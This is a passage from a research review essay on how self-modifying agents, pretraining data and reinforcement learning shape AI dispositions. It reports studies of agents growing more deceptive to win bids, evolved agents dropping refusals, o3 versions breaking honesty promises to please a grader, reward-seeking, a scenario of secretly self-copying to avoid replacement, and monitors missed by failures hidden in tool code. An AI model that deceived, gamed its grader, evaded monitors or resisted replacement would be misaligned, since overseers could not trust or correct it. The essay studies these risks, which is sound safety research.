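| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
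| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population follows it. Their experiment cannot show this, because the process they call evolution is a single rewrite of a text. The experiment does not meet two of Lewontin's conditions, since there is no population and no agent leaves more copies than another.

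Before any rewriting, each model also told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of single-turn sessions. On average, the rewrite increased the number of deceptive claims by about a tenth, while the share of bids won rose more than sixfold. The lies may have become more convincing, but the agents probably also learned to present their bids better.

The researchers also tried steering the rewrite towards honesty or deception. When told to favour honesty, Gemini won every bid, but it and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this guidance. Strategies from rewrites that encouraged deception worked better in new settings. With them, Gemini and Qwen won every bid in nine scenarios they had not seen, whereas Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. This advantage in new settings is the paper's best support for Hendrycks, since a trait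 that succeeds almost everywhere would spread if success determined which agents people copied.

The study provides much less evidence about open-ended search. The high rate of deception at the start came from models that were already trained and had been told to win. The deception could reflect the human writing they learned from, later training that taught them to seek reward, or the role they were given.

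### Agents that retrain or reconfigure themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested some systems that do change a model's weights. In one, Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. This resembles the part of Clune's programme in which an algorithm generates its own learning environments. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after this training on standard tests of how models handle harmful requests, and safety fell in every case. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing every 10 steps, and safety declined gradually.

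A second system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by setting itself tasks based on its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer recognized the websites as dangerous.

Of the recent experiments, these come closest to showing that training on self-chosen tasks can damage a model's dispositions. The models became less cautious, but the tests do not indicate that they gained goals of their own. It is also unclear whether choosing their own tasks caused the change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safety, so perhaps any further training that leaves safety out has this effect. A fairer test would give another copy of the model the same amount of training on tasks that people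 chose.

An agent can come to refuse fewer harmful requests even when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4% when given the saved strategies. Developers could presumably undo this damage by deleting the strategies, which would not work if the damage were in the weights.

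Das and colleagues examined how such changes carry over from one task to another. Their benchmark, SEABench, puts an agent in charge of a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of its 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks followed by five safety tests. During the ordinary tasks, the agent may revise either its operating instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. A second agent that cannot change itself takes the same safety tests. Across three models, each kind of agent takes 720 tests.

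The self-evolving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also failed on safety in 316 of the 720 tests. The unchanged agents never did, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the evolved one would fail. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they do not show how often agents fail on safety in normal use, but they make it likely that the agents' revisions caused some additional harm.

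The failures typically began with a sensible shortcut that the agent later applied too widely. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. SEABench does not reward agents for spreading copies of themselves, so these failures are not evidence for or against Hendrycks's prediction. They do show that an agent can become less safe without competition or a hostile user, by continuing to use methods that worked before.

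Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of such mistakes. For Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from revised instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. Once the mistake was part of a tool's code, the agent could use the tool without writing anything suspicious.

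## Studies of language models, before and after training by reward

Most of these evolving agents began as pretrained language models, so pretraining, rather than search, may explain much of their behaviour. Belrose and Pope expect pretraining to give a model basic human values. The cleanest test of what pretraining contributes is to change the training text and keep everything else the same, but this requires training a new model for each change.

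Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Each version took about 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train, and the versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic news reports, lectures and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

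Each model then answered 4,174 questions that put an AI assistant in a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, an assistant designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers kept the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

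| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% suggest a weak preference rather than a settled disposition. The good examples had by far the clearest effect, which extended to situations they did not describe.

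This result supports only part of the case for imitation. The text a model learns from affects how it expects an AI to act. But ordinary web text led to more misaligned choices than the same text with most of the discussion of AI removed, and the text that helped most was written by other AI models for this purpose. Human writing in general apparently isn't a reliable source for training a well-behaved model, because it includes a lot about dangerous machines.

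The researchers next gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model given bad examples ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. None of this training rewarded outcomes, so it is still unclear whether the good dispositions would survive outcome-based reinforcement learning.

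### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the simulator theory to finished assistants. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly deal with the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the system behaves.

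Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

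Studies of the networks' internals support the same conclusion. Patterns of activity that represent a concept before the later training usually represent a similar concept afterwards. Some patterns are active when a model processes text by sycophantic or secretive people, and when researchers artificially strengthen these patterns, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive too.

This is fairly good evidence that finished models draw on characters from human writing, but not all of those characters are decent. In one of the essay's examples, the model, before any later training, continues a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant character fully explains the model's behaviour. The network might have aims of its own and play the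 Assistant to serve them, or it might be more like an operating system, running the character without having any aims.

### Questionnaires and agents

Tice and colleagues measured dispositions by asking a model to choose between two described actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model would act. They compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the model is told in a short paragraph that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. In the agent's version, the news of the replacement is in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files, with no mention of copying and no question to answer.

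The agent has to notice that the email matters, work out what it could do, and take a series of actions whose results change what it sees next. The program around it also organizes its reasoning and memory. A model can therefore give the right answer on the questionnaire and still act badly as an agent, or give the wrong answer and never think of acting on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and accept that answers might predict actions after all. They also think much alignment training has the same weakness, since it works mainly on what models write in response to short descriptions.

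The 9% from the pretraining experiment is thus best read as a measure of what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose. If the persona account is right, those predictions determine what the Assistant does. But the experiment did not test the models on a long task with tools.

### What reward does to the starting point

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible solution is

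π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and cheating earns one point more than honest work. The share of cheating rises to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 60% with β = 0.2. That last increase is the same as the one ten generations of selection produced in the earlier example of deceptive agents. The mathematics has the same form because a higher reward multiplies an answer's odds much as extra copies multiply a variant's odds.

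Evolution, however, began with simple replicators, whereas the starting probabilities here come from human text and any later training. A behaviour that begins at one in a billion stays below one in a million at β = 0.2, even with the same one-point advantage. A weaker penalty reduces this protection, and as β approaches zero, almost all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward, provided the starting model could produce them at all.

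The same formula shows how reward can change a trait that nobody meant to reward. If z is some measurable trait of an answer, such as its length, then

dE[z] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, z)

As the penalty weakens, the average of z rises whenever answers with more of the trait tend to score better. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of this relation for reinforcement learning and identify it as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models they trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

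*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a larger test. Its equation predicts that reward rises faster when a model's attempts at the same task differ more in score. The researchers fitted one constant on a single training run, and their predictions then correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A related equation also predicted, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, whether an unwanted behaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. The behaviours they then suppressed were minor, such as unnecessary formatting, so the success does not show that the method can predict scheming.

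These results suggest that the starting model matters for safety. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from Geodesic, which also ran the pretraining experiment, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which a model's initial tendencies affect how it behaves after reinforcement learning. If so, examples of good behaviour in pretraining could help even if later rewards are imperfect, as long as the good behaviour also earns a high reward.

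### When training teaches a model to cheat

The formula treats every answer separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so strengthening one kind of answer can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

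Marks and colleagues explain this by what such code implies about the person writing it. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so training on the code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If so, changing the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code should help, because writing it is then ordinary obedience. Models trained on the same code with these changed prompts no longer become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

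The insecure-code models learned from examples, so imitation alone can spread bad behaviour when the examples are bad. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite work, including a 2025 Anthropic study, showing that training on open reward hacking also increases misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. They suggest that models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Inoculation prompting reduces this misaligned behaviour too, but only partially.

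In their own experiment, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, the researchers looked for this separate goal directly. It is hard to detect because a model with the goal of pleasing its grader behaves just like one with the goal of doing what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may disbelieve it or recognize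 a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor:

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it had become more sensitive to the grader during training, not simply more dishonest. But late versions that had seen none of the documents also broke the promise close to 87% of the time.

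In 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues gave models documents in which the grader's preference on a harmless matter, such as quotation marks, conflicted with that of users or developers. Later versions from the training run followed the grader's preference more on average, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

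Because the versions came from the same run, this is unusually direct evidence that reward training, rather than pretraining, increased reward-seeking. But it is only one run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward training does not always produce reward-seekers.

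Researchers also disagree about what happens to the Assistant during long reward training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that its character can drift substantially, because rewarding outcomes favours reasoning about how to achieve them, which tends to lead to goals like acquiring resources. One reader, commenting on *The persona selection model*, predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will distort the existing character rather than replace it with another. If that is right, the result might resemble nobody in the training text, and knowledge of human characters would be a poor guide to its behaviour. The o3 results do not settle this, because they also fit a familiar human character, the student who cares only about the exam.

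Developers can also reward good character. OpenAI has studied whether reinforcing traits such as admitting uncertainty, staying open to correction and applying fair standards improves alignment more broadly. Its models' scores on these traits rose substantially between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much these rewards contributed, and the scores come from test scenarios. Nothing in the formula makes reward training harmful in itself, because it strengthens whatever scores well, including honesty if the grader can recognize it.

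### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

A common remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more kinds of task, because the wrong lesson will eventually lead to low reward on some of them. This may not work for reward-seeking, since doing whatever the grader rewards earns high reward on every graded task.

*Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* sets out a simple model of the problem. Let p be the chance that an AI reasons about how to get reward in some environment, a its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

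R = pa + (1 − p)b

If training adjusts the log-odds of p in the direction that raises R, they change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). This makes growth about 250 times slower when p is 0.001 than when p is one half. Meanwhile, the local skills keep improving, so in a single environment b may catch up with a before p has grown much, and reward-seeking then loses its advantage.

If reasoning about reward transfers between environments, practicing it in one makes it more likely in all the others, while a trick that works in only one game or codebase does not help elsewhere. Beyond some number of environments, reward-seeking therefore takes over before skills specific to one environment can catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes.

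Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organizations, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to test them.

The toy model's prediction matters for Clune's programme because generating an endless variety of environments is its third pillar. The prediction applies to some open-ended systems more than others. Novelty search has no reward to seek, and POET's walkers had no concept of a grader, so their p was effectively zero. A language model does have that concept, because people often write about tests, scores and rewards. The riskiest approach may therefore combine the two methods by training a pretrained model on an endless supply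 of automatically graded tasks. Clune's OMNI system already comes close to generating such tasks.

The toy model depends heavily on its assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that transfer between environments adds up simply, which its author considers unrealistic. Many useful skills also transfer widely. One commenter points out that arithmetic probably does, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore favour honest general competence if that earns as much reward as studying the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and that none is certain to arise. Techniques such as inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations score nearly as well as these.

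### Whether imitation will remain central

Human text provides less protection if future systems hardly learn from it. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for an agent meant to improve the user's health. Silver and Sutton acknowledge risks but also see a safety benefit, because developers could adjust the reward when people show signs of concern. That would help with mistakes people notice in time, but much less with an agent that has learned to keep its users looking satisfied.

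Steven Byrnes also expects a different kind of AI to matter most. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he attributes human intelligence mainly to a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which he considers different from language models and more powerful. If he is right, much of the evidence about personas would be of little use for understanding the most dangerous systems. People often copy others because they want to, for example to be liked, while a pretrained model copies human text without being rewarded for it. A brain-like learner would get its values largely from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that reproduces human social instincts.

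Pope would reply that brains, too, learn mostly by prediction. People sometimes do what they expect someone like themselves to do, even when they don't want the result, so predicting and wanting are less distinct than the contrast suggests. But a good reward function is still needed, because people who grow up in similar surroundings can differ greatly in how much they care about others.

An agent that never stops learning would also be harder to test, because its values could change over months of work after the test. Developers could let copies of the agent keep learning in many simulated settings and watch how they change. That would catch a change that appears within a few simulated weeks, but perhaps not one that depends on years of experience or on power the simulation does not offer.
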